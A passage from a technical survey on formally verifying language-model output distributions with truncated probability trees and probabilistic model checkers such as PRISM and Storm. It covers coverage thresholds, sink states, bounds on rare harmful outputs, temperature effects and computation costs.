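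The branching factor usually falls as the output gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. They conclude that models become more predictable by conditioning on their own text, and that alignment makes them more predictable from the start. Unexpected messages from a simulated environment also raised the branching factor, so verification may need a larger tree when it starts after a surprising tool result than after a routine one.

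A more detailed prompt does not reliably make the tree smaller. Including more text from a news article generally lowered the branching factor, but including a longer list of banned words raised it. The tree can be extremely small for memorized text. Mudireddy and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.11 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B along an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which would correspond to about five likely outputs at L = 20. Copyright checks on famous passages can therefore take unusually little computation, as long as the output stays on the memorized text.

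Temperature has a more predictable effect, because lowering it always reduces the entropy of a step unless all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. The first step of the three-token example has 0.51 bits at T = 0.5, 1.16 bits at T = 1 and 1.47 bits at T = 2. With 20 such steps, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the number of likely outputs by a factor of more than 7,000. Raising the temperature can make a previously conclusive verification inconclusive. For Spieker and colleagues' planners trained on 30 and 70 percent of the data, at every tested temperature up to 1, the chains placed at least 90 percent of the probability on correctly ordered plans for at least 97 percent of the parts. At 1.3, the share of parts that reached 90 percent dropped sharply, because much of the probability had moved to tokens too unlikely for the chains to include.

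Because so many factors affect entropy, measuring it for the actual prompt is safer than taking it from a published table. One can estimate HL by sampling, say, 50 outputs of length L at the intended temperature, adding up the entropies of the steps along each one, and averaging the totals. At L = 20 this takes 1,000 forward passes, each of which returns all the probabilities needed. If the totals differ widely between outputs, the 2^(HL) estimate is unreliable. Small samples can also miss rare branches with high entropy. Yang and colleagues found that the estimated entropy kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64.

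### Rare failures are in the tail

The most likely outputs are enough to estimate the probability of something common, such as a positive tone, but they may not include a rare failure. Suppose a chat model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99.9 percent of the time and complies otherwise. Its branching factor is very low, so a tree that covers 99 percent of the probability may be small, but it may contain no harmful outputs.

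Covering the tail requires many more outputs. In the two-token example, going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the probability raises the number of outputs from 43,000 to 133,000, which is 13 percent of the full tree. Spieker and colleagues' chains for their best-trained planner left 2.5 percent of the probability unresolved. Lowering the cutoff for including a token from 0.5 percent to 0.01 percent only reduced this to 1.9 percent. For the version trained on 10 percent of the data, no plan in the chains broke the ordering rule, but 15.5 percent of the probability was on continuations outside the chains, which could still break it.

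*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tail can contain harmful answers that greedy decoding misses. The researchers gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks and used a classifier to judge the answers. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Some of this increase may come from the classifier, since one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as having received a harmful answer. Results from few samples also did not predict results from many. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per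 request.

Such probabilities matter more when more people use the model. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure with probability one in a million occurs about once a day on average if the model answers a million such requests daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model can appear safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Building a tree can rule out a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ only if the unresolved mass is below 10⁻⁶, however few outputs carry the first 99 percent.

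## Choosing which tokens to keep and accounting for the rest

A tree that leaves out unlikely outputs can still give reliable results if its builder records how much probability is missing. Without that record, a result of 0.001 could mean that an event is rare, or that the tree omits most of the outputs where it happens. Two procedures from the same research group send the omitted probability to sink states, so the model checker can calculate its total along with the result.

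### A coverage threshold and a cap

Gross and colleagues control the size of the tree with a coverage threshold α and a cap k. For every prefix shorter than L, LLMChecker takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on the prefix and sort all V tokens by probability.
2. Keep the most likely tokens, one after another, until their probabilities sum to at least α or there are k of them.
3. Create a state for each kept token, with the token's original probability.
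4. Create one sink state and give it the remaining probability.

At the first step of the three-token example, α = 0.8 keeps both a and b, since a alone has only 0.7. Together they cover 0.9, and the sink gets the remaining 0.1. With k = 1, LLMChecker would keep only a and send 0.3 to the sink. The cap k is for steps where the model is very uncertain. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, α = 0.8 alone would keep 800 of them, while adding a cap of 15 would keep 15, covering 1.5 percent of the probability.

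One could also leave out the sink and rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1. Gross and colleagues decided against this because they wanted the chain to stay close to the model. Rescaling also makes the result harder to interpret, because the computed probability of reaching a label can then be too high or too low. With the original probabilities, it can only be too low, as long as the sink does not have that label.

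LLMChecker stores the oracle's number in every state, but a sink represents many texts, so it gets a placeholder number. If the placeholder satisfies the query, as −1 would for `gender < 0`, the model checker counts all the unresolved probability mass as satisfying the query. A separate label for sinks avoids this.

### A threshold per token and four end states

Spieker and colleagues keep every token with a probability of at least 0.5 percent, however many there are. They also stop following a path when its total probability falls below 10⁻⁴, or when it reaches 20 tokens without ending. Every path finishes in one of four end states, which show why it stopped:

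| End state | What it collects | Is the verdict known? |
|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | Complete outputs | Yes, from the oracle |
| INVALID | Prefixes that break the output format | Yes, if no continuation can repair them |
| LOW_PROB | Tokens below 0.5 percent and paths below 10⁻⁴ | No |
| TRUNCATED | Paths that reach 20 tokens without ending | No |

The four probabilities must sum to 1, so their sum is a useful check on the code. In all 37,554 chains for the manufacturing planner, the sum was within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

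The depth limit means different things in the two procedures. LLMChecker evaluates the partial text at length L, so text that reaches L gets a verdict. Spieker and colleagues check properties of complete outputs, so an output still unfinished after 20 tokens gets none.

The path floor limits the size of the tree regardless of vocabulary size. A sampled output begins with at most one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length sum to at most 1, and so no more than 10,000 of them can have a probability of 10⁻⁴ or higher. With a depth limit of 20, the language model therefore runs on at most about 200,000 prefixes.

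However, a fixed threshold per token does not guarantee any coverage. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 percent, which is below the threshold, so the chain keeps none of them. The omitted tokens can have a total probability of almost V times the threshold. For the planner, with V = 53, this bound is about 26 percent per step. For V = 150,000, it exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. Keeping the loss below 1 percent per step at that vocabulary size would require a threshold of about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

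### Why the truncated chain gives two bounds

Spieker and colleagues prove that the truncated chain gives a lower and an upper bound on the true probability. Let M be the language model, D the truncated chain, and φ a property that only complete outputs can satisfy. Then

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(LOW_PROB) + P_D(INVALID) + P_D(TRUNCATED)

The lower bound holds because every complete output in D is also an output of M, with the same probability. M may have other outputs that satisfy φ, but these can only add to the total.

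For the upper bound, the tokens of any output of M that satisfies φ trace a path through D that either reaches SUCCESS or enters a sink. If it reaches SUCCESS, the lower bound already includes the output. If it enters a sink, the probability of entering the sink at that point is the total probability of all outputs that leave the tree there, whether or not they satisfy φ. So the satisfying outputs outside the tree have at most the total probability of the sinks.

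If a format error is permanent, no output that passes through INVALID can satisfy φ, so this term drops out of the upper bound. The upper bound is then the lower bound plus the unresolved mass.

In the three-token example, suppose the builder cuts every token with a probability below 0.15. At the first step it cuts c (0.10). After a, it cuts b and c, which have a combined probability of 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14. It keeps the output b, which satisfies "b appears" whatever comes next. The lower bound is therefore 0.20, the unresolved mass is 0.24, and the upper bound is 0.44. The true value of 0.30 lies between the bounds, since the lower bound leaves out ab (0.07) and cb (0.03).

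Stopping at b also keeps the interval narrow. If the builder continued past b and labelled only full-length outputs, further cuts could move some of the 0.20 to the sink. Nazeri and colleagues note that the harmful leaves of any partial tree give a valid lower bound, so keeping the wrong tokens weakens the bound but does not make it false.

If the sinks have the label "unresolved", a model checker can compute both bounds directly:

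- `P=? [ F "error" ]` gives the lower bound.
- `P=? [ F ("error" | "unresolved") ]` gives the upper bound.

The second query is safer than adding two separate results, because the sum would double-count any path that enters an error state and later a sink.

### A result of zero does not prove absence

The lower bound is a cautious figure to report for a desirable property. If a truncated chain gives a lower bound of 97 percent for correctly ordered plans, the true probability is at least that high. The same kind of bound is optimistic for a failure, because the true probability of failure may be higher. A lower bound above zero proves that the failure can happen, but a lower bound of zero means only that no output in the tree fails.

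Gross and colleagues write that a probability of zero verifies that a model shows no bias in the bounded generation process. A zero result does establish this for the outputs in the tree, but not for those in the sinks. To show that a failure has a probability below q in the model itself, the upper bound must be below q, which requires the unresolved mass to be below q as well.

Lower bounds can also make a model look worse than it is. Spieker and colleagues counted the parts for which the chain placed at least 90 percent of the probability on correctly ordered plans. These made up 25 percent of parts for the planner trained on 10 percent of the data, 58 percent at 15 percent, and 97 percent at 30 percent. They conclude that the planner needs at least 30 percent of the data for the ordering rule to hold across nearly all parts. But even with 10 percent of the data, no plan in the chains broke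 the rule, so the upper bound was 1 for every part. A part with more than 10 percent unresolved mass could not pass the test, however good its plans were. The rise from 25 to 97 percent therefore shows how much could be proved from the chains, and the model trained on less data may have followed the rule equally well.

### Small losses at each step add up

A tree that keeps a share c of the probability at every step keeps c^L after L steps. Keeping 90 percent at each step leaves only 12 percent after 20 tokens.

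| Kept per step | After 5 tokens | After 20 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | almost nothing |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

Under the rule of Gross and colleagues, the tree keeps at least α^L of the probability mass, provided the selected tokens reach α at every prefix. It often keeps more. For example, if α is 0.8 and the first token has probability 0.95, that step loses only 5 percent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails when the cap k ends the selection before it reaches α. They use α = 0.99 and L = 8, which would guarantee 92 percent, but they also set k = 2. If the two most likely tokens cover 90 percent at each step, their tree keeps only 43 percent. The harm probabilities they found for four chat models, 0.002 to 0.211, are therefore lower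 bounds, and some of the difference between the models could come from different amounts of unresolved mass.

The same calculation shows how uncertain the gender results of Gross and colleagues may be. For Mistral 7B and the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, they found a probability of 0.0365 that the text leans towards male terms. Even if the selection reached α at every prefix, the tree may have kept as little as 0.8⁵ = 0.33 of the probability. That would leave 67 percent unresolved, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.0365 to 0.71.

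The unresolved mass may be even larger, because the cap probably ended the selection at many prefixes. The numbers of states and transitions imply that the tree kept an average of about 12 tokens per expanded prefix, close to the cap of 15. Gross and colleagues do not report the probability of the sinks, which would show whether the unresolved mass is larger.

They also conclude that the model is biased towards men, since the corresponding result for female terms is only 0.0030. Male terms are 12 times as likely among the outputs in the tree. The omitted outputs may well show a similar pattern, but the bounds don't prove it, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely. They would separate only if the unresolved mass were below 0.0335, the difference between the two results. With five tokens, this requires keeping about 99.3 percent of the probability at each step.

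### What a larger tree adds

Gross and colleagues also compared three settings for Gemma-2B on the same prompt, again asking for male terms:

| α | k | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 911 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 499 | 0.004 |

The stated length is L = 2, but the state counts match three generated tokens. With α = 1.0 and k = 9, every expanded prefix gets nine successors and a sink, so three steps give 1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911 states, while two would give 101.

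The largest tree has 19 times as many states as the smallest and raises the result by only 0.001. The smallest tree may be good enough for a quick comparison between models, but all three results are lower bounds, so their agreement does not show that they are near the true value. Even when the cap k does not limit the selection, α = 0.9 allows 27 percent of the probability to be unresolved after three tokens, so the interval for the largest tree could reach from 0.005 to 0.276. With k = 9, no coverage is guaranteed. The largest tree kept about 28 tokens per expanded prefix on average, which suggests that nine tokens often covered less than 90 percent of the probability.

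### Lowering the threshold for the manufacturing planner

Spieker and colleagues tested how much a lower threshold per token helps, using 200 parts and the planner trained on 70 percent of the data. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 percent raised the probability of SUCCESS only from 0.9746 to 0.9747. It rose noticeably only at 0.01 percent, to 0.981, with 1.9 percent unresolved. Because the result looked stable at 0.1 percent, someone who stopped there might have taken it as final.

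The remaining 1.9 percent did not disappear when they also lowered the path floor to 10⁻⁶. They call it irreducible and explain it as probability spread over many alternatives, each below the threshold. The numbers are consistent with this explanation. If a plan has 15 tokens, a loss of 1.9 percent is about 0.13 percent per step, which 50 tokens with 0.0026 percent each would account for. But the loss is irreducible only at the thresholds they tried, because a tree without cuts leaves no mass unresolved except outputs that exceed the depth limit. In the 15-token example, a threshold below 0.0026 percent would add about 750 branches, which is manageable with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a similarly thin spread could add millions.

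The path floor matters more when the outputs are diverse. A floor of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to 13.3 bits, so if the total entropy of an output is well above 13 bits, even typical outputs fall below the floor. This may have happened with the molecule generator, where the average probability of SUCCESS was only 0.248 for the 90 prompts that led to at least one chemically valid molecule.

Raising the depth limit would close very little of the gap, although Spieker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to that limit and suggest raising it. TRUNCATED had an average probability of 0.018 over all 200 prompts. Even if all of this came from those 90 prompts, it would average only 0.04 for them, leaving about 0.71 in LOW_PROB or INVALID.

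### Temperature and the decoder in use

A temperature change can undo a careful choice of thresholds, as the sharp drop in the planners' results at T = 1.3 showed. That drop came from probability moving into the sinks, so it is not in itself evidence of badly ordered plans. Spieker and colleagues describe temperatures up to 1 as the certified safe range. But of the four versions they tested at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, the one trained on 1 percent of the data passed the 90 percent test for only 79 percent of the parts even at T = 0.5.

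The same caution applies to their estimates for repeated sampling. For this weakest version, they calculated that the chance of getting at least one correctly ordered plan in ten samples was 1.00 at T = 0.5, 0.52 at T = 1 and 0.34 at T = 2. These figures count only the plans kept in the chain, so the true chances at T = 1 and T = 2 could be much higher. At T = 1, complete plans in the chain had a total probability of 0.128, while LOW_PROB had 0.863.

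Many applications already cut unlikely tokens when they generate text. Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest tokens up to a total probability p, top-k sampling keeps at most the k likeliest, and both rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. A chain that models such an application should apply exactly the same cuts and rescaling. The omitted tokens then have probability zero in the process being verified, so the cuts leave no probability unaccounted for.

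This can narrow the bounds considerably, as *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows for Qwen3-4B. Its verifier computes bounds on the probability that a code completion of up to 32 tokens passes a security check. A prompt counts as undecided if 0.9 lies between its bounds. The table gives averages over 300 prompts.

| Decoder | Upper minus lower bound | Undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|
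| T = 1, all tokens | 0.248 | 144 |
| T = 0.75 | 0.131 | 98 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.042 | 54 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 0.011 | 9 |
| Greedy | 0.000 | 0 |

Each row describes a different output distribution, so the narrow bounds in the lower rows do not apply at T = 1. A company that controls its own decoder can use those bounds. Anyone can change the decoding settings of a model with public weights, so the full distribution is safer to check.

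For the first row, the verifier also cut tokens to save work. At each step it kept at most 500 tokens and 99 percent of the probability, and it added what it cut to the upper bound. Losing 1 percent per step could add up to 28 percent over 32 tokens, but these cuts and a limit on the number of stored sequences together removed only 1.8 percent of the probability on average. Most of the gap of 0.248 came from sequences the verifier had not explored. On this task, Wadhwa and colleagues kept an average of only 4.5 tokens per step across five models, so strict coverage does not always require many tokens.

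### Choosing the parameters

The analyst first sets U, the largest unresolved probability mass at which the conclusion would still hold. For an output of L tokens, the tokens kept at each step must then cover at least (1 − U)^(1/L) of the probability, or roughly 1 − U/L. For U = 0.01, this is 99.8 percent at L = 5 and 99.95 percent at L = 20.

A small sample of outputs can quickly show in advance whether a setting is far too coarse. The unresolved mass U is the probability that a generated output leaves the tree before it gets a verdict. To estimate it, one can sample 50 outputs, check at each step whether the chosen rule would have kept the sampled token, and count the outputs that contain a cut token. If 30 do, about 60 percent of the probability is unresolved. The same sample can be used to compare many values of α, k and the thresholds, because every forward pass returns all V probabilities.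 A sample of 50 cannot confirm that U is below 1 percent.

| Parameter | How to choose it | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage α | At least (1 − U)^(1/L) | The unresolved mass is larger than the result or the difference of interest |
| Cap k | As high as memory allows | The cap ends the selection before α at many prefixes |
| Threshold per token | Below U/(L · V) for a guarantee, otherwise by trying lower values | The result still rises at the lowest value |
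| Path floor | Far below the probability of a typical output, 2^(−HL) | LOW_PROB stays large when the threshold per token falls |
| Depth limit | Longer than nearly all sampled outputs | TRUNCATED has a noticeable probability |
| Decoder settings | The same as in use | The chain keeps tokens that the application never generates, or the reverse |

*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for a threshold for chains with infinitely many states, using the same kind of sink and bounds. For a model of a genetic switch, stopping at a path probability of 10⁻³ gave an interval from 0 to 0.9997, which is too wide to be useful. The tool then divides the threshold by 1,000, builds a larger chain, and repeats until the interval is narrower than 0.001. The final interval was 0.99174 to 0.99180. With a language model, each such reduction can take a lot of computation, so smaller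 reductions and a fixed limit on forward passes are more practical.

A per-token threshold also uses those passes on branches that are less probable than some it cuts. It cuts a first token with a probability of 0.4 percent, while the path floor lets other branches continue down to 0.01 percent. Expanding the cut token would resolve up to 40 times as much probability as expanding one of those branches. When the unresolved mass is still too large, reopening the most probable cut branches is therefore better than lowering every threshold.

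## What building and checking the chain costs

Reopening a cut branch takes at least one more forward pass, and the oracle has to label every text the branch adds. Time, as well as memory, therefore limits the size of the tree.

A verification run has five stages. The program runs the language model on each prefix it will extend, passes the new texts to the oracle for labelling, and writes the chain to a file. The model checker then reads the file and constructs the chain in memory, which is called model building, and computes the probability. Encoding time is the total time for the first three stages.

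| Stage | Amount of work | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | One per expanded prefix | A large language model, a long prompt, a large vocabulary |
| Labelling | One oracle call per text | A neural classifier instead of a word list |
| Writing | One entry per transition | A wordy text format |
| Model building | One entry per transition | A format that the tool has to parse and search |
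| Checking | One multiplication and one addition per transition | Cycles, which a prefix tree does not have |

A prefix is expanded once the language model has processed it and its successors are in the tree. If the tree keeps 12 tokens per expanded prefix, each forward pass produces 12 new texts for the oracle.

All five stages should take time roughly proportional to the size of the chain. Published timings follow this pattern for encoding but not for model building and checking.

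### Encoding takes about a tenth of a second per state

Gross and colleagues report encoding time separately from the combined time for building and checking. The table shows their four largest chains for the prompt "The player won because" and the query for male terms, all with the same coverage threshold, cap and length.

| Model | States | Expanded prefixes | Encoding | Building and checking |
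|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 2,250 | 2,662 s | 55 s |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 3,761 | 3,031 s | 258 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 15,932 | 19,128 s | 14,025 s |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 19,534 | 23,023 s | 25,020 s |

The published counts of states and transitions determine the number of expanded prefixes. Because every absorbing state has a self-loop, the number of expanded prefixes is twice the number of states, minus the number of transitions, minus 1. The Gemma-2B tree with nine tokens per step has 911 states and 1,730 transitions, which gives 91 expanded prefixes. This matches the count by level, 1 + 9 + 81.

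Encoding took 0.09 to 0.16 seconds per state. It took 1.2 seconds per expanded prefix for Gemma-2B, Llama 2 and Mistral, and 0.8 seconds for Genstruct. So encoding time grew about linearly with the size of the chain, as expected.

The forward passes probably account for only a small part of the encoding time in the gender experiment. In another experiment, Gross and colleagues had Gemma-2B continue the words "Our story" and labelled the texts with a readability score, a simple formula based on sentence and word length. Encoding took 0.08 seconds per expanded prefix, including the forward pass. If the passes were equally fast in the gender experiment, they took at most 7 percent of its encoding time. Labelling presumably took most of the rest. The gender oracle may have been slow, since the paper mentions semantic similarity and classification methods as ways to measure gender bias.

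However, three smaller runs with Gemma-2B and gender labels took only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per state, so the speed of the oracle or the server must have varied too. An estimate of 0.1 seconds per state is accurate enough to tell whether a run will take an hour or a day, but timing each stage separately would be more useful.

### Building and checking grows much faster

The largest chain in the table has 15 times as many states as the smallest and takes 455 times as long to build and check. If the time is proportional to a power of the number of states, the exponent is log 455 / log 15, or about 2.3. Between the two largest chains alone, it is 1.9. At these exponents, doubling the number of states multiplies the time by about four to five.

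Building and checking takes 2 percent as long as encoding at 16,913 states, but slightly longer than encoding at 255,085 states. By extrapolation, a chain of a million states would take about a day to encode and four to six days to build and check. That chain would be four times as large as any that Gross and colleagues built, and the estimate assumes the same hardware, software and file format.

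The problem itself does not require this growth. The backward pass uses each of the Mistral chain's 490,635 transitions once. An ordinary processor can perform that many multiplications and additions in well under a second, but Storm took almost seven hours.

An unsuitable numerical method is an unlikely explanation. Even if the checker doesn't use the tree structure and updates all states repeatedly, each sweep makes the values correct one step further from the end. A tree with L = 5 therefore needs about six sweeps, or three million multiplications. PRISM also offers topological value iteration, which orders the updates by the structure of the chain and needs only a single backward pass on a tree.

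Memory was not the problem either, although it often is in explicit-state checking. At 16 bytes per transition, the Mistral chain occupies about 8 megabytes, and the server had 2 terabytes. According to PRISM, its default engine can normally handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC, so 255,085 states is small by the usual standards of model checking.

Gross and colleagues seem to have built each chain twice. They encoded it once and then checked one query for male terms and another for female terms, which for Mistral took 25,020 and 25,751 seconds. The state counts also differ, at 255,085 and 260,351. Presumably Storm built the chain separately for each query and stopped wherever the query was already decided, which happened more often for male terms. Storm can also build the chain once and check several properties listed in one file. If most of the time went into building, this would have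 saved about seven of the 14 hours.

### The file format is the likely cause

LLMChecker writes its chains in the PRISM language, which is designed to describe large systems briefly by having one command cover many states. A command has a condition, called a guard, and a list of possible next states with their probabilities. But the file for a prefix tree needs a separate command for almost every state.

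In *UMB*, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) tested PRISM on randomly generated transition systems, with every state listed explicitly in the PRISM language. PRISM parsed a file with 10,000 states in seconds but could not parse one with 100,000 states within an hour. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explicit files and the many lookups needed to process them. The number of states alone cannot explain it, because PRISM parses compact descriptions of systems with tens of millions of states in seconds.

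A user, Abdulaziz (2022), had described the same problem four years earlier in *Problem with running PRISM*. Abdulaziz reported that the explicit engine took 2,953 seconds to build a model with 59,049 states, and that the sparse and hybrid engines did not finish building it in four hours. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that the file was too large and that building a model from it would be slow with any engine. He recommended listing the transitions in a plain table instead.

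The timings from Gross and colleagues fit this explanation well. Storm took 15 seconds to build and check a chain with 9,637 states, and interpolating between the Genstruct and Llama 2 chains gives about an hour for 100,000 states. But the parser test used PRISM, and their timings came from Storm, which has its own parser. It is therefore an inference that the file format caused their slowdown.

The way a model checker uses the commands could also produce an exponent close to 2. PRISM's *Parallel Composition* explains that a command applies in a state if its guard is true there. If a tool finds the commands that apply by testing every guard in every state, a file with n states and n commands needs n² tests. That would be 65 billion tests for the Mistral chain, or 2.6 million per second over the seven hours. The rate for the Llama 2 chain would be 2.5 million per second. The similar rates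 suggest that Storm may work this way, but they don't prove it.

Repeating one of the large runs would help settle the question, because Storm prints separate times for parsing the input and constructing the model. If these steps together take nearly all of the seven hours, a different file format should remove most of the delay.

### Formats that list the transitions directly

The simplest alternative is a plain text table. In PRISM's .tra files, the first line gives the numbers of states and transitions, and every other line describes one transition. The line "0 1 0.7" means state 0 moves to state 1 with probability 0.7. Labels go in a separate file. Storm reads a similar format, but files exported from PRISM need small changes by hand. Storm also has its own text format, DRN.

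Text files still require the tool to convert every number. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore developed the unified Markov binary format (UMB), which stores the chain in nearly the same form it will have in memory. A UMB file is an archive with a short, readable text index and a set of binary arrays. For a Markov chain, the main arrays contain the target and probability of each transition and the position where each state's transitions begin.

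In the full tree of the three-token example, suppose the empty output is state 0, the outputs a, b and c are states 1 to 3, and the two-token outputs are states 4 to 12. The transitions are also numbered from 0, in order of their starting state. The position array begins 0, 3, 6, 9, so the transitions of state 1 are numbers 3, 4 and 5. For these transitions, the target array contains 4, 5 and 6, and the probability array contains 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model checker finds a state's transitions without searching, however large the chain is.

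A label such as "has_b" takes one bit per state. UMB can also store the values of variables, such as the oracle's score and the step, so queries like `gender > 0` remain possible. With 8 bytes per number, the main arrays for the Mistral chain would take about 10 megabytes.

PRISM and Storm, the two model checkers that language model studies have used, can both read UMB files. PRISM supports the format from version 4.10, and the command `prism -importmodel chain.umb -ex` loads a file with the explicit engine. The release announcement of Storm (2026) lists UMB among the additions in version 1.13.0, although Andriushchenko and colleagues already used it with version 1.12. A third model checker, mcsta, maps the file directly into memory. The Python library umbi can write UMB files, so an extraction script does not have to produce the binary arrays itself.

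Andriushchenko and colleagues compared model file formats on 36 standard benchmark models. All three tools loaded UMB files much faster than they built the same models from descriptions in the PRISM language. Loading and checking together were also consistently faster with UMB, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. UMB files were about as large as DRN files, but Storm wrote and read them much faster. Compression saved space but made writing considerably slower, so it is probably not worthwhile for a file needed only once.

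None of the 36 benchmark models was a prefix tree. The gain could well be larger for a prefix tree, because prefix trees lack the compact descriptions that the benchmark models had. But nobody seems to have published timings for a language model's chain in UMB.

For simple queries, the model checker may be unnecessary. The extraction program already has the probability of every leaf, so it can answer a query about complete outputs by adding the probabilities of the leaves with a given label. Spieker and colleagues computed one of their eight properties this way and used PRISM for the other seven. A model checker is still useful for more complicated formulas and for checking the program's sums.

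### Estimating the time for a planned run

A short trial with the intended language model, oracle and file format gives a better estimate than published figures. If the planned tree has a million states and keeps 12 tokens per expanded prefix, about 923,000 of the states are texts, including about 77,000 expanded prefixes, and the rest are sinks.

If a forward pass takes 0.3 seconds, all the passes take about six and a half hours. An oracle that takes 0.1 seconds per text adds 26 hours, so replacing the oracle would save more time than speeding up the language model. A word list that takes 0.1 milliseconds per text would check all the texts in a minute and a half.

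Two changes can also speed up the forward passes. LLMChecker's published algorithm is recursive and processes one prefix at a time, but a graphics processor can usually handle many prefixes together in little extra time. Prefixes in a tree share their beginnings, so a program can keep the intermediate results for the shared part and run only the newest token through the model. Neither change affects the chain, apart from small rounding differences in the probabilities.

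The trial should time building and checking for at least two sizes of chain, such as 5,000 and 20,000 states. If the time rises about fourfold, growth is linear and the estimate can be scaled up in proportion to the number of states. If it rises about sixteenfold, growth is quadratic, and changing the file format before the full run will probably save the most time. Very small chains are a poor guide because starting the tool takes most of the time.

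### Timings for a vocabulary of 2,700 tokens

Spieker and colleagues measured extraction and checking separately for their molecule generator on a laptop-class computer with 32 GB of memory. They built one chain for each of 200 short prompts.

| | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| States | 13,150 | 37,397 |
| Extraction | 485 s | 1,364 s |
| Checking with PRISM | 43 s | 370 s |

Processing the 200 prompts took about 29 hours. On average, extraction took 11 times as long as checking. If the largest chain was also the slowest, then from the average to the maximum, extraction time grew in proportion to the number of states, while checking time grew in proportion to the number of states raised to the power of about 2.1.

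Gross and colleagues measured nearly the same pattern with a different model checker, computer and language model. Interpolating Storm's times gives about 31 seconds for 13,150 states and 460 seconds for 37,397, compared with PRISM's 43 and 370. Both groups wrote their chains in the PRISM language, so the file format is more likely to explain the pattern than a weakness in one of the tools. Spieker and colleagues used PRISM 4.10, so they could have switched to UMB without changing the model checker.

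### The effect of vocabulary size is still unknown

Spieker and colleagues conclude that both extraction and checking time grow faster than linearly with vocabulary size. The molecule generator's vocabulary is 51 times as large as the manufacturing planner's, and the time per prompt is almost nine minutes, compared with less than a second for the planner.

But the result depends on which version of the planner serves as the comparison:

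| Planner's training data | Average states per chain | Molecule chains are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 934 | 14 |
| 5 percent | 55 | 237 |
| 10 percent | 16 | 807 |
| 70 percent | 18 | 731 |

The chains grew much faster than the vocabulary when compared with those of the well-trained planners, but much more slowly than the vocabulary when compared with those of the planner trained on 1 percent of the data. Training data alone changes the size of the planner's chains by a factor of 57, which is more than the difference in vocabulary size.

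The molecule generator has a more open-ended task and a much larger network, with 87 million parameters. The planner has four layers and a width of 64, or a few hundred thousand parameters, so each forward pass takes far less compute. The planner's oracle checks the order of manufacturing steps, while the molecule generator's runs a chemistry program.

Chain size can vary greatly even when the vocabulary hardly changes. Genstruct-7B is a further-trained version of Mistral 7B with almost the same vocabulary. In Gross and colleagues' results, Mistral's chain had nine times as many states as Genstruct's and took 97 times as long to build and check, with the same prompt and settings.

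Spieker and colleagues' path floor and depth limit restrict the tree to about 200,000 prefixes for any V, so the number of states cannot keep growing faster than the vocabulary. Unless the sinks are stored separately, the number of states has nearly the same limit as the number of prefixes. A larger vocabulary can enlarge the chain up to this limit, but only if the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

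V has only a modest direct effect on the forward pass. At the standard GPT-2 width of 768, which matches the molecule generator's parameter count, computing the scores for 2,700 tokens accounts for about 2 percent of the multiplications in a pass. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 56 times as large, would increase the same network's total multiplications by a factor of about 2.3. The program also has to sort or scan V probabilities per pass, which takes time roughly proportional to V but is normally fast.

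A controlled experiment would change only the vocabulary. The molecule generator uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of tokens, so stopping earlier gives a smaller vocabulary for the same data. One could train the same network on the same molecules with vocabularies of, for example, 300, 1,000, 2,700 and 10,000 tokens, using several random seeds for each. The prompts, oracle, computer and file format would stay the same.

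The comparison should cover equally long pieces of molecules, because a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens for the same text. The thresholds should leave the same unresolved probability mass in every chain, since a fixed cutoff of 0.5 percent per token removes different outputs when the tokens are longer. Reporting the entropy and the time for each stage would show whether a change in running time comes from more branches, slower forward passes or slower model building.

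A test that needs less computation could measure how much time a larger vocabulary adds directly. One could add tokens to an existing model and give them scores so low that their total probability is negligible. The chain would stay practically the same, so any extra time would come from computing and sorting the added scores. If this extra time is small, vocabulary size affects the total time mainly through the number of likely continuations, and entropy would predict the total time better than vocabulary size.

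## Expanding the most probable sequences first

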